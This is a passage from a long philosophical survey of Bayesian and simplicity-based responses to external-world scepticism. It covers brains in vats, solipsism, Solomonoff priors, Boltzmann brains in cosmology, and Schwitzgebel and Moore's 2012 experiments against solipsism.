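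The sceptic can reply that scientists would not choose at random. Huemer agrees that it is better to consider what the scientists might want and be able to do, but he thinks this hardly helps the sceptic. The scientists might want to give the brain constant pleasure, a sensation of purple or a funny story, and many of these aims make more sense than a perfect imitation of an uneventful life in the early twenty-first century. Even if they wanted that, they would need equipment that never visibly failed and an enormous program with no noticeable bugs. He gives no figure, but he thinks a brain in a vat would almost certainly have experiences unlike ours.

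The narrow vat hypothesis adds that the brain's experiences are orderly, so its prior probability is

P(vat and order) = P(vat) × P(order | vat)

and the small number that was a likelihood on the broad hypothesis is now a factor in the prior. Suppose that realism and the broad vat hypothesis start out equally probable, and that orderly experience has a probability of one half on realism and one in a thousand on the vat hypothesis. Orderly experience then shifts the odds to 500 to 1 in favour of realism. If both sides include orderly experience in their hypotheses from the beginning, it no longer shifts the odds, but they start at 500 to 1.

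Realism does not guarantee orderly experience either, since accurate perception of a chaotic world would also be chaotic. The realist therefore has to assume that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws. Huemer points out that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis needs the same assumption about its brain, vat and computer, and even then gives us little reason to expect orderly experience.

This reply does not work against radical solipsism, which involves no tank or computer. The solipsist has to assume an orderly stream of experience, while the realist has to assume an orderly world with observers in it. Huemer's argument counts against a solipsist who expects random experiences, but it does not show which kind of order has the higher prior probability.

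His argument also relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. The result can depend on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose someone took between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If every speed between 50 and 100 miles an hour is equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers the second answer because the speed explains the duration. He admits that he has no complete rule for such choices, but says that both of his ways of dividing the vat's possibilities favour realism, and that a sceptic who prefers another way should produce it.

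He also considers a hypothetical hidden source of experience that could explain only experiences roughly like ours. He thinks we would take it seriously as a new theory about the world, as astronomers took Copernicus's, and not as a sceptical hypothesis. Sceptical hypotheses are weak because they could explain any experience.

### Layers of deception

In *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, Bradley (2021) sets aside Huemer's likelihoods and considers versions of realism and scepticism that both imply exactly the experiences we have. He asks how much two rules about simplicity would help the realist.

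One rule for assigning prior probabilities relies on the fact that we can always make a theory more complicated, though there may be a simplest one. The probabilities of an endless series of theories must add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink. Unless we arbitrarily favour a middling degree of complexity, the simplest theory should get the highest probability.

Bradley applies this rule to layers of simulation. At level 1 there is a single universe, and nobody in it builds a realistic simulation. At level 2 somebody does, and the people inside mistake it for basic reality. At level 3 those people build a simulation of their own, and so on. Dreams within dreams, or demons deceived by greater demons, would form similar series. Level 1 has the highest prior, and nobody at that level is deceived if only simulated people are deceived.

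The rule does not say how quickly the probabilities should fall. If each level is a tenth as probable as the one before, level 1 has a probability of 90%. If each is 99% as probable as the one before, level 1 has a probability of only 1%. Both series shrink steadily and add up to 1. Bradley expects the fall to be slow, so that realism is more probable than any single level of simulation but less probable than all of them together. (Some people at the higher levels are not simulated, so the exact figures also depend on how many simulated people there are, the question behind Nick Bostrom's simulation argument.)

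The second rule starts from the number of versions each kind of theory has. Suppose a simple theory has three versions, a complicated one has five, and we give each theory a probability of 1/2. If we divide each half equally among the versions, each simple version gets 1/6 and each complicated one gets 1/10. Bradley argues that sceptical hypotheses have more versions because they involve more universes. A universe either obeys Newton's laws or does not, so there are two possibilities for one universe and four for two.

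In this example, the complicated versions still add up to 1/2. The rule gives us a reason to think any particular sceptical story less probable than a particular version of realism, but someone who doubts the external world does not have to choose one story. Bradley concludes that simplicity supports realism, but too weakly to satisfy most opponents of scepticism.

His rule about complexity could even help the solipsist. If we measure complexity by the number of things outside the mind, the simplest hypothesis is that there are none, while Bradley's series begins with a universe that already exists. The rule gives Reichenbach's physicist a reason to prefer one bird to two, but it would also be a reason to prefer none at all.

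Tomoji Shogenji grants the sceptic that a neutral statement is safer than a definite one, but he proposes judging hypotheses instead as statisticians judge models, by how well they fit the data and how complex they have to be to do so. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten points that a straight line only comes close to, but it will often predict an eleventh point less well than the line. When two hypotheses fit equally well, the simpler one is preferable, and Shogenji argues that this lets us reject the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis.

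Statisticians have good reason to penalise complexity, because flexible models fit accidents in the data as if they were patterns and so make worse predictions. But a vat hypothesis empirically equivalent to realism always predicts as well as realism does. Shogenji's test therefore gives us a reason to choose the simpler hypothesis, but we still need a reason to think it is more likely to be true.

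### The shortest program

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff found a way to assign a prior to every hypothesis that we can write as a computer program. We choose a general-purpose computer, find the shortest program for each hypothesis, and give the hypothesis the weight

2^(−L)

where L is the length of that program in bits, the zeros and ones that computers use. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis whose program is ten bits shorter starts out 1,024 times more probable. A million zeros have a very short program, which simply gives the instruction to print zero a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results.

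This prior counts heavily against a solipsist who can only list experiences one by one. Listing one of Huemer's random images takes about 24 million bits. A program that computed a whole world from a few laws and then picked out what one observer in it would see might be far shorter than a list of that observer's experiences.

But the program has to specify the observer's place in the world as well as the world itself, as Müller (2024) points out in *Algorithmic idealism*. Specifying the place can take more bits than specifying the world. A library of every possible 500-page book is easy to describe, but specifying which book an observer is reading takes about as many bits as listing the letters in it.

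We can compare the cost of the stream of experience with the cost of a world and an observer's place in it. Let K be the length of the shortest program, and leave chance events out for simplicity. Then

K(stream) ≤ K(world) + K(place in the world) + c

where c is a small fixed number of bits for joining the two parts. This must be true, because a program that works out a world and reads off one observer's experiences is itself a program for those experiences. The stream alone can therefore never cost appreciably more than a world plus a place in it.

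Whether this helps the solipsist depends on which program is shortest. Suppose that describing the world takes 1,000 bits and locating the observer in it takes another 500, while the shortest program that predicts my experiences without computing a world takes a million. For the shorter description, the solipsist has to use the 1,500-bit program. That program calculates the tide while I am asleep and the state of a cat's stomach when no one is watching, and the solipsist then has to say that only the final output exists. Helmholtz's idealist was in the same position and could say only that things happen as if there were a material world.

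Solomonoff's prior therefore makes solipsism very improbable if the solipsist wants laws that refer only to experience, and if such laws are much longer than the realist's. It does not help against a solipsist who uses the realist's calculations, because it assigns the program the same weight whether or not the intermediate steps describe anything real.

The weights also depend on the choice of computer. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so program lengths on two computers differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. Someone could design a computer on which a single short instruction sets up a vat. A difference of 1,000 bits would change the odds by a factor of 2 to the power of 1,000. Enough evidence will eventually outweigh the choice of computer if two hypotheses make different predictions, but not if they are empirically equivalent.

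### Starting from the observer

Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, uses Solomonoff's ideas to try to explain why we seem to live in a world. In his theory, algorithmic idealism, an observer at a given moment is a pattern of information, which he calls a self state. The observer is not fundamentally located in any world. The theory specifies only the probability of each possible next state, given the present one.

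The simplest version of Müller's theory represents a self state as a string of zeros and ones that grows one digit at a time. Solomonoff's method of prediction gives the chance of each new digit. Forecasters normally use this method to predict the output of an unknown source. In Müller's theory the digits have no source, and the predicted probabilities are the actual chances of what will happen to the observer. After a run of n ones, for example, the chance of a zero next is usually of the order of 1/n, so patterns tend to continue.

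Müller uses a theorem he published in 2020 to explain why we also seem to find lawful surroundings. Let μ be any process that produces digits with probabilities a computer could calculate, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. With probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances for the observer's next digit approach those that μ gives. The observer can then predict well by acting as if it lived inside μ, a process with a simple beginning and simple laws. Müller thinks this describes very well what we mean by an external world.

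The theorem guarantees simpler worlds a higher minimum probability, but the minimum for any particular world can be tiny. If the program for μ takes 300 bits, that minimum is about 1 in 10^90. The theorem gives us a reason to be less surprised that our laws are simple, but it does not show that we should have expected a world much like ours.

Müller admits that his argument may look "suspiciously solipsistic", and he tries to show that observers can share a world. Suppose I see my friend Bob watching a sunrise. The laws of my apparent world give the chances of how Bob's brain will change, while Müller's basic law gives the chances of what Bob will experience. Müller proved for the simplest version of his theory that the two sets of chances converge as Bob's self state takes in more information about the world. If Bob's self state contains too little information, they can differ, and what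 I see happen to Bob is then a poor guide to what he experiences.

Müller is not a solipsist, because he holds that all self states exist as mathematical structures whether or not I experience them. They are part of an external world in the broad sense, as other minds were for Berkeley. Radical solipsists would reject the self states they don't experience for the same reason they reject tables.

*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated account of the theory, describes an unsolved problem. In the simplest version, a self state never loses a digit, so observers cannot forget anything. Müller is looking for a version that allows forgetting and keeps the theorems. He thinks the theory would fail if it predicted, for example, large fluctuations in the laws of nature that we do not see. But its predictions are meant to agree with those of physics in ordinary laboratory situations, so no ordinary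 experiment would favour it over realism. Müller suggests that people could in principle test it privately, for instance by dying, but could not report the result.

The theory explains the appearance of a world by assuming that a method of prediction that works well for us is a basic law. A realist can say that the method works because there is an orderly world to learn about. Choosing between the two explanations again depends on priors, because it requires judging which assumption is more plausible at the start.

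### Where priors come from

Some Bayesians think priors are a matter of personal judgement. Shogenji thinks that if they are right, some philosophers would be disappointed, but it might not be a disaster, because most people judge the natural world to be more probable than the brain-in-a-vat scenario. Berry, in *External World Skepticism, Confidence and Psychologism about the Problem of Priors*, argues that we should expect priors to depend partly on human psychology, and that this need not make them unreasonable.

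Berry imagines that everything beyond a certain distance from me is pea soup. As I move, the soup around me forms a copy of a lasting, lawful world. This is a difficult case for Putnam and Chalmers, because it is hard to believe that "Mount Everest" refers to distant soup. Our experience fits this hypothesis as well as it fits realism, so any confidence that it is false must come from our priors.

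Berry shows that the rules of probability require us to be very confident about some things that could have been otherwise, even before looking, contrary to what a sceptic might say. Twenty independent statements, such as that the first American president liked peanut butter and that the second one did, have 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of true and false. The probabilities of these combinations add up to 1, so at least one combination has a probability of less than one in a million, and we must be more than 99.9999% confident that it is false. Bradley gives a simpler example. He thinks, though he gives no argument for it, that we should be more than 99.99999% confident that the world does not consist entirely of a one-legged giant.

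The sceptic can still ask why the soup hypothesis should be one of the claims we reject so firmly. Berry doubts that a general principle will answer this. Suppose we draw balls from an urn and they are all black. At some point it becomes reasonable to be 60% confident that every ball in the urn is black, but any exact number of draws seems arbitrary. When Carnap tried to work out a logic of learning from experience, he had to choose how quickly people should learn, and anyone who wants to learn at all has to make a choice like this.

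Berry compares justification with edibility. Edible things have nothing deep in common except that humans can digest and get nourishment from them, yet there are facts about what is edible. Mathematical proof is similar. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from standard axioms, but nobody would accept a single step from the axioms to the theorem as a proof, because humans cannot see that the step is valid. A proof needs smaller steps that we find obvious. Creatures who found the single step obvious might count it as a proof.

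Berry thinks that what we call justified confidence depends partly on which theories humans find plausible before they have evidence. Other creatures might start from different priors and use a different standard, and Berry accepts that they could be right by that standard. The account can exclude tendencies that we would give up after reflection or that make us less likely to reach the truth, so it doesn't have to count every human prejudice as justified.

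This is a good answer to a sceptic who says that our priors are unreasonable because we cannot derive them from a general principle, but it does not show that those priors are likely to lead us to the truth. If the pea-soup hypothesis were true, people with our psychology would still find it implausible and be justified in Berry's sense. Berry also does not answer the separate argument that, because the soup hypothesis might be true, we do not know that it is false. In the same way, someone can be very confident that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing that it will.

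### One per cent

Berry gives no figure for how confident we should be in realism. Schwitzgebel arrives at his figure of about 1% for all radical scepticism by considering specific reasons for doubt. He sees no good reason to assign even a 0.0001% chance to the idea that aliens put his brain in a vat last night. He takes dreams more seriously, because people often dream and experts disagree about how closely dreams can resemble waking life. He assigns a 20% chance that he is wrong about what dreams are generally like. If he is wrong, he assigns a 20% chance that he often has dreams as ordinary as an afternoon in his office, which makes the overall chance that such dreams are common 4%. He therefore thinks it unreasonable to put the chance that he is dreaming now as low as 0.001%, and settles on about 0.1%, give or take a factor of ten.

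He gives a similar figure to simulations that are small or about to end. Like Chalmers, he does not count a large, stable simulation as a sceptical scenario. He also leaves a little doubt for possibilities he has overlooked or underrated. He lists radical solipsism among his sceptical scenarios but gives no separate figure for it.

These estimates draw on what we seem to know about sleep and computers, so they are not priors in the strict sense. Someone who initially thought solipsism as probable as realism would have no reason to accept them. They are more useful to people who already believe in an external world and want to know how confident they should be.

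Schwitzgebel thinks even a small doubt can affect what we do. When he was working on a section about dreams, he jumped into the air while walking across an empty campus to see whether he could fly. He later estimated that there had been a 0.3% chance he was dreaming and, if he was, a 50% chance he would fly. If flying in a dream gains 100 points and a failed jump while awake loses 0.1, the jump had an expected value of about +0.05, slightly better than walking on.

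He also gives about 0.1% to the possibility that we are badly wrong about our place in the universe, because he thinks cosmology is too unsettled to rule this out.

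## Boltzmann brains and theories that undermine their own evidence, 1895 to 2026

Physics suggests one way we could be badly wrong about our place in the universe. Some well-supported models of the universe seem to predict that, long after the last stars have died, particles will occasionally come together by chance to form a Boltzmann brain, a conscious brain with false memories. If the universe lasts long enough, such brains will vastly outnumber people who were born and grew up, and some will have experiences exactly like ours. If these models are right, deceived brains will actually exist, whereas a brain in a vat is only a possibility.

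### Order by chance

The entropy of a system depends on how many arrangements of its particles would look the same to us. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is

S = k log W

where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. Suppose ten gas molecules move about at random in a box. There is only one way for all ten to be in the left half, but there are 252 ways for five to be in each half. The even split therefore has a higher entropy, and we will find it 252 times as often. The second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, is on this account only overwhelmingly probable. The probability of a fall is

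P ∝ e^(−ΔS)

where ΔS is the size of the fall, in units that make k equal to 1, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If a certain fall has a chance of one in a million, a fall twice as large has a chance of about one in a million million.

In the 1890s critics of Boltzmann objected that particles in a confined space must eventually return almost exactly to their starting arrangement, so entropy cannot rise for ever. The physicist Sean Carroll describes two of Boltzmann's answers in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). One, now called the past hypothesis, was that the universe began in a very improbable state of low entropy. The other, which Boltzmann credited in 1895 to his former assistant Dr Schuetz, was that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium, its state of highest entropy, and that our part of it is a rare fluctuation. Living things could exist only in such a region, so we should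 not be surprised to find ourselves in one.

Arthur Eddington found the flaw in the second answer in 1931. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so a universe that contains mathematical physicists by chance should be as disordered as their existence allows, without billions of orderly stars. Richard Feynman added that if our surroundings were a fluctuation, we should find disorder whenever we looked at a new part of the sky. In 2004 Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo extended this reasoning to the smallest fluctuation that contains an observer, which is roughly a lone brain, and concluded that nearly all observers should be lone brains.

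Carroll argues that evolution is a much easier way than chance to make a brain on Earth only because the early universe had extremely low entropy. Starting from equilibrium, chance would first have to produce a whole living planet, which is far less likely than producing one brain. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) objects to arguments that merely count the possible states containing brains. It argues that gravity changes how much weight each state should get, and that brains then become much more likely in star systems than in a fluctuation of a smooth early universe. Carroll's estimate relies instead on how often fluctuations would occur in the almost empty universe of the distant future.

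### Universes that last too long

For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had no reason to worry about Boltzmann brains, because they thought the universe would either collapse fairly soon or expand until its matter had thinned out to nothing. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy, called the cosmological constant. If so, the universe would expand for ever, and each observer would be surrounded by a horizon, with no signal from beyond it ever reaching them. According to quantum theory, such a horizon gives off radiation, so space would never cool completely. It would stay in equilibrium, like Boltzmann's gas, at about 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero.

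Carroll estimates how often a brain would appear in the cold radiation. He assumes that it needs at least a gram of matter, and divides the energy in that gram by the typical energy of a particle in the radiation. This gives a fall in entropy of about 10^66 and a rate of about e^(−10^66), which is so small that it hardly matters whether we measure it per second or per billion years. An object a thousand times heavier would need a fall of 10^69, so whole planets would be much rarer than brains.

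| | Lasts about as long as ours has so far | Lasts about e^(10^122) seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observers | Between 10^11 and 10^124 | Between 10^11 and 10^124 |
| Boltzmann brains | Practically none | About e^(10^122) |

The wide range for ordinary observers does not affect the outcome, which depends on whether brains can form by chance at all and whether the universe lasts long enough.

Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind raised the problem in its modern form in 2002. They assumed that the region inside a horizon has finitely many distinct quantum states and that these describe everything. Such a system can never settle down permanently, so fluctuations of every kind must keep occurring. Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack have argued that without this assumption, empty space would settle into a state in which nothing changes. A particle detector placed there would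 register particles, but empty space contains no detector, so no events would occur that could build a brain. Other physicists disagree, because the answer depends on what counts as an event in quantum mechanics.

The prediction also depends on the energy of empty space staying constant. Carroll (2013), in *The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains*, introduced a paper with Boddy on whether the Higgs boson could prevent Boltzmann brains. The measured properties of the Higgs suggest that space might one day change to a state of lower energy, in bubbles that spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything inside them. To prevent the brains, about one bubble would have to form in each region the size of the visible universe in a time comparable to the universe's present age. Otherwise the space between the bubbles would grow faster than they could fill it. Even at that rate, the chance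 of a bubble reaching the Earth in a given century would be only about one in 100 million.

In a multiverse, a collection of many universes, comparing the number of normal observers with the number of Boltzmann brains can involve infinities. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes universes with a few normal observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains. Cosmologists disagree on how to compare these numbers across a whole multiverse, and different methods can give opposite answers.

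### Carroll's argument

Carroll rejects the obvious argument against such a model, which is that almost all observers in it are Boltzmann brains, and I am not one, so the model is probably wrong. He argues that no observation of mine proves I am not a fluctuation, since chance could also produce the arms and office I see. Such a fluctuation would be much rarer than a lone brain, but in a universe that lasts long enough, most observers with exactly my evidence would still be fluctuations.

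Feynman's test does not help either. Suppose I detect the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, suspect that it is a fluctuation, and look again a second later. A fluctuation would almost certainly be gone by then, and the radiation is still there. But most observers who seem to remember making this check would themselves be fluctuations, with a false memory of it.

Carroll therefore argues that models of this kind are "cognitively unstable", a phrase he takes from the philosopher David Albert:

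1. We have reason to accept the model only because of our observations and what we have learned about physics.
2. If the model is true, nearly all observers with our evidence are chance fluctuations.
3. So if it is true, our memories of those observations, and of learning any physics, are probably false.
4. So anyone who accepts the model for this reason has to give up their reason for accepting it.

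He concludes that we should give such models a prior probability of zero, or very nearly zero, "if only on pragmatic grounds". He admits that the universe might still be like this, and that we might be fluctuations with false memories.

If the premises are correct, the argument shows that we cannot accept the model on the evidence that seemed to support it. It does not show that the model is false, because how long the universe lasts does not depend on what we are justified in believing. Carroll goes further and gives the model a very low prior, on the grounds that science would otherwise be impossible. Coliva defends belief in the external world in a similar way, by arguing that justification would be impossible without it.

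The argument also fails against a sceptic who suggests, without appealing to cosmology, that I am a Boltzmann brain. Like the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, this suggestion does not rely on telescope readings, so it cannot undermine its own support.

### Evidence from a source that may be broken

Chalmers has suggested in a footnote that the belief that one is a Boltzmann brain is unstable. Matthew Kotzen replied to Carroll that instability alone is not enough to reject a hypothesis. In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025), Elga argues that there is no instability.

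Elga imagines that you swallow a pill from what you think is a bottle of aspirin. You then read the label, which says the pills make people hallucinate random descriptions of drugs on pill bottles. If you trust your eyes, you have taken a drug that makes them untrustworthy, but once you distrust them, you seem to have no reason to think you took it.

The puzzle disappears once we ask how likely you were to see that label if you had taken the drug, and how likely if you had not. Suppose you were certain beforehand that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only this drug could make you misread it. Without the drug, you could not have seen those words, so you must have taken it, even if you are now hallucinating. Suppose instead that the drug makes people see 100 random characters, while a factory mistake would put a real drug's description on the wrong bottle. Seeing a readable description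 is then almost conclusive evidence that you did not take the drug.

A Boltzmann brain's experiences would nearly always be a meaningless jumble, like Huemer's random images. Coherent experience is therefore far more probable if I am a human being in a universe without Boltzmann brains than if I am a Boltzmann brain. Elga argues that, on this assumption, I should conclude that the universe is too small to contain Boltzmann brains, even if the astronomical evidence seems to suggest otherwise. Page (2017) had already argued in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule out such theories.

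As with the brain in a vat, this argument doesn't apply to a hypothesis that specifies exactly the experiences I have, but most of the improbability moves into that hypothesis's prior probability.

Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, explains why the apparent evidence for a self-undermining theory does not support it. He distinguishes primary evidence, such as what a telescope detected, from our evidence for it, which is mostly records and testimony. If our memories of those records formed by chance, they would be no more likely to describe an accelerating universe than a slowing one, so they could not favour the theory that predicts the acceleration.

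### Accepting the brains but not being one

Elga and Page keep trusting their senses by rejecting the model. Dogramaci (2019), in *Does my total evidence support that I’m a Boltzmann Brain?*, thinks we can accept the model. He compares our situation with a drug trial in which 90% of the subjects receive a drug that makes them see an apple on the table, and the rest receive a placebo. A subject who sees an apple should conclude that it is probably a hallucination. They know about the trial independently of seeing the apple, so they can stop trusting their eyes and still know the figures.

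We know about Boltzmann brains only through science that also implies that we have human bodies and live on an old planet. Dogramaci argues that we cannot drop the part about ourselves and keep the rest, so our total evidence supports the view that we are ordinary people. He grants that every Boltzmann brain with the same evidence should reason in the same way and would rationally reach a false conclusion.

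Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, give a Bayesian argument that I am not a Boltzmann brain. If the odds that I am a Boltzmann brain rather than an ordinary observer start at 1 to 100, they become even only if my evidence is a hundred times more probable on the hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain. My evidence is in fact less probable on that hypothesis, because a Boltzmann brain could have any experience at all, so the odds fall. This holds even if the evidence strongly supports a model with vast numbers of Boltzmann brains. The paper assumes that we already have an answer to ordinary scepticism, and argues only that cosmology does not make the sceptical problem worse.

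Anyone who accepts such a model and remains confident that they are human has to reject a principle of indifference. Suppose I know that there are 1,000 observers with experiences exactly like mine, and that 999 of them are Boltzmann brains. According to the principle, I should be 99.9% confident that I am a Boltzmann brain. Pittard defends the principle in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*. When we choose between theories about the world, we can prefer the simpler one, but here every possibility involves the same world and differs only in which observer I am. It is hard to see what could favour one observer over another with the same evidence.

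Pittard also thinks the usual debate concentrates on the wrong danger. Suppose the apparent evidence for vast numbers of Boltzmann brains became as strong as the evidence that there is more than one galaxy. Given the principle of indifference, I could not believe the prediction and still trust my memory. Either an exceptionally well-supported science would have gone wrong, or something, such as a conspiracy or a very realistic dream, would have misled me about what scientists had found. If the apparent evidence were strong enough, the second alternative could become more probable. I would then have to doubt much else that I believe, even though I did not think I was a Boltzmann brain. Pittard accepts that the present evidence is far too weak for this, because cosmology is still unsettled.

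### Which moments to take as given

All these arguments depend on trusting some records of the past. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, ask what justifies that trust. They treat the entropy of the universe as a random process that follows the same rules at all times and in both directions of time. If S(t) is the entropy at time t, then for any interval k

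P(S(t+k) = a | S(t) = b) = P(S(t−k) = a | S(t) = b)

If we know only that entropy is low today, we should expect it to be higher tomorrow and, by the same rule, to have been higher yesterday. Today's order would then be a fluctuation, and our records would probably be accidents. To reach a different conclusion, we have to assume a value for the entropy at some other moment, and the laws of physics do not determine which moment to choose.

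| Moments taken as given | What follows about entropy |
|---|---|
| The present | It was higher in the past, which is the Boltzmann brain hypothesis |
| The year 1000 | It has risen since then, but was higher before |
| The Big Bang | It has risen ever since, as the second law requires |
| The Big Bang and the present | It has risen over the long run, but for some values it would have fallen very recently |

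Assuming only the state of the world in the year 1000 gives a physical hypothesis similar to Russell's five-minute hypothesis. It does not undermine itself in the way Carroll describes, because every modern experiment took place after 1000, when entropy was rising and records were reliable. So even if Carroll's argument works against lone brains, it does not rule out this hypothesis.

Wolpert and colleagues think we should take as given every value that we have good reason to believe, and no others. We have evidence of the entropy both now and near the Big Bang, so we should use both, and for suitable values this rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. But we know about the Big Bang from records, and a record tells us about the past only because of the second law. A crater on the moon, for example, is a sign of an earlier impact because craters do not form by chance. We therefore need the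 second law to trust the records that we use to establish it. This reasoning is consistent but circular, so it gives someone who trusts neither the second law nor the records no reason to accept them.

They also examine the instability argument. Let a be the statement that our records are reliable, and b the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. The argument assumes that P(b | a) is close to 1, because reliable physics leads to Boltzmann brains, and that P(a | b) is close to 0. By Bayes' theorem,

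P(a) / P(b) = P(a | b) / P(b | a) ≈ 0

so b must be far more probable than a. If we add that our records are almost certainly reliable, P(b) would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. At least one of the three assumptions is therefore false, but the contradiction does not show which. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the standard argument does not establish the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and that the standard criticisms do not refute it.

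They leave aside which cosmological models predict Boltzmann brains, and this limits their solution. In a universe that expands for ever from a low-entropy Big Bang, the brains form long afterwards, so taking the Big Bang as given does not exclude them. We also have to assume that the present is about 14 billion years after the Big Bang, and a Boltzmann brain in the distant future could believe that too.

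### Rejecting models to keep the records

Carroll says cosmologists should change a model in which Boltzmann brains dominate until they no longer do, or find a better one. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) applies this test to a universe that repeats the same history forever. The number of Boltzmann brains in each cycle is the rate at which they form multiplied by the length of the cycle and the volume of space. For ordinary observers to outnumber them, the cycle must be shorter than a certain limit, and a length of about e^(10^122) is far too long.

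Cosmologists inferred this limit, rather than measuring it, from the premise that most observers in a good model should be able to trust their records. They need that premise anyway, because without reliable records they would have no data to fit a model to. But since they use it to choose the model, they cannot then cite the model's lack of Boltzmann brains as evidence that their records are reliable.

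*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that cosmologists should not judge models in this way. Even in a universe with no Boltzmann brains, someone with no prior preference for orderly explanations would have to conclude that they were probably a Boltzmann brain. With a prior like Solomonoff's, which favours patterns that a short program can produce, an observer will expect an ordinary future even if they know the universe is full of Boltzmann brains. On this view, the problem comes from the prior, so changing the cosmology does not solve it.

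Müller's algorithmic idealism builds the same preference into the laws of nature. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate the theory, using the Boltzmann brain problem as their main test. McQueen defends realism. Müller holds that a person on Earth and a Boltzmann brain with the same memories and experiences are the same self state, so there is no further fact about which of them I am. I can ask only what I will experience next, and because my memories are orderly, the theory makes it very likely that my next experiences will be orderly too. A realist can adopt the same prior and expect the same future, but still has to say whether the one having the experience is a person on Earth or a Boltzmann brain in empty space.

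## Three experiments against solipsism, 2012

Radical solipsism is the view that nothing exists beyond one stream of experience, whereas a brain in a vat or a Boltzmann brain would still exist in some kind of world. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Alan Moore, then his graduate student, tested solipsism by experiment in 2012 and published the results in 2015. Like Russell, they wanted to show that realism explains experience better than solipsism does. They looked for tasks on which the two views would predict different results, rather than relying on familiar examples such as a hungry cat.

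Schwitzgebel was the subject of all three experiments, and he allowed himself only what a solipsist could also accept:

- knowledge of his own current experiences, by introspection
- his memory of what had happened since the experiments began
- the concepts he already had, without assuming that they referred to anything outside his experience
- ordinary scientific reasoning, as far as it assumes nothing about an outside world

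Because he did not assume that anything had existed the day before, he did all three experiments in one day without a break. He had drafted most of the paper beforehand, with dummy results based on trial runs, so that he could think the whole argument through that day. He could have made a similar case from old memories of being outwitted, but people remember such things selectively. He set aside doubts about induction, and the suggestion that the world began two seconds ago, because he was arguing only against solipsism.

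There is a logical reason to use experiments instead of a proof. In *Solipsism for everyone*, McCarty (2020) constructed a formal language for a solipsist and showed that valid deductions from premises the solipsist accepts yield only conclusions that are also true on the solipsist's view. If McCarty has described solipsism correctly, any successful refutation must use another kind of inference.

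### What solipsism predicts

Schwitzgebel failed to draw the queen of clubs by force of will, but this refutes only a solipsist who claims to control everything they experience, as some remarks by Locke, Berkeley and Fichte suggest a solipsist must. Other solipsists can attribute the failure to laws or randomness within experience.

Schwitzgebel and his collaborator therefore predicted instead that if my conscious mind is all there is, nothing in the universe can reason better than it does or preserve a detail it has lost. In a comment on his blog post *Is Solipsism Simple* (2012), Schwitzgebel says the main idea behind the tests is that a solipsist has trouble explaining the distinction we naturally make between what we know and what is already true but we don't know yet.

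### Prime numbers

In the first experiment, an apparent spreadsheet produced twenty numbers between 1000 and 4000, leaving out multiples of 2, 3 and 5. Schwitzgebel spent about two seconds guessing whether each was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). He then had the spreadsheet label each number "prime" or "nonprime", and checked all twenty by hand, which takes at most fifteen divisions per number. If solipsism was true, he expected the labels to be no more accurate than his guesses.

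His calculations agreed with the spreadsheet on 19 of the 20 numbers and with his guesses on 11. Most of the guesses were hunches, though 3913 struck him at once as not prime (it is 13 × 301). He repeated the test with Roman numerals, and the spreadsheet was right on 19 and his guesses on 13. If the spreadsheet and his guesses were equally accurate, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time in the first round and 4.4% in the second. He later found in his notes a probable slip in his long division and another in converting a Roman numeral, so the spreadsheet seems to have contained no mistakes.

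Schwitzgebel and Moore later discovered that the narrator of Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* performs a similar test. *Proof that the external world exists* (2014), a blog post, quotes the passage. The narrator requests figures from a satellite about its orbit, puts the printed answer in a drawer without looking at it, and spends an hour or more calculating the figures himself. He reasons that if the satellite's figures came from his own deranged mind, they could not match his calculations. But a mind that can do the calculation in an hour might have done it earlier without noticing. This possibility is a problem for the narrator, who wants to know whether he is mad, but it does not help a radical solipsist, who denies that the mind has an unconscious part.

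### Forgotten lists

In the second experiment, Alan Moore, or what seemed to be Alan Moore, read out 20 three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel recalled as many as he could, then tried to pick out the original 20 from a list of 40. They did the same with 20 groups of three letters, adding a two-minute delay. Schwitzgebel recalled 7 numbers and recognised 14, and recalled 8 letter groups and recognised 18. Moore then showed him what Moore said were the original lists.

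If solipsism is true, nothing had preserved the items Schwitzgebel had forgotten, so the lists should have contained them only by chance. Because he couldn't remember the items, he couldn't check for them directly, so each list was built by a rule that he learned only at the end. The numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012, which is 0.000497017892644…, so without the opening zeros the list began 497, 017, 892, 644. The letters were every second letter of the best-known lines of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, starting with IAE and DEM. Schwitzgebel confirmed by hand that both lists followed these rules.

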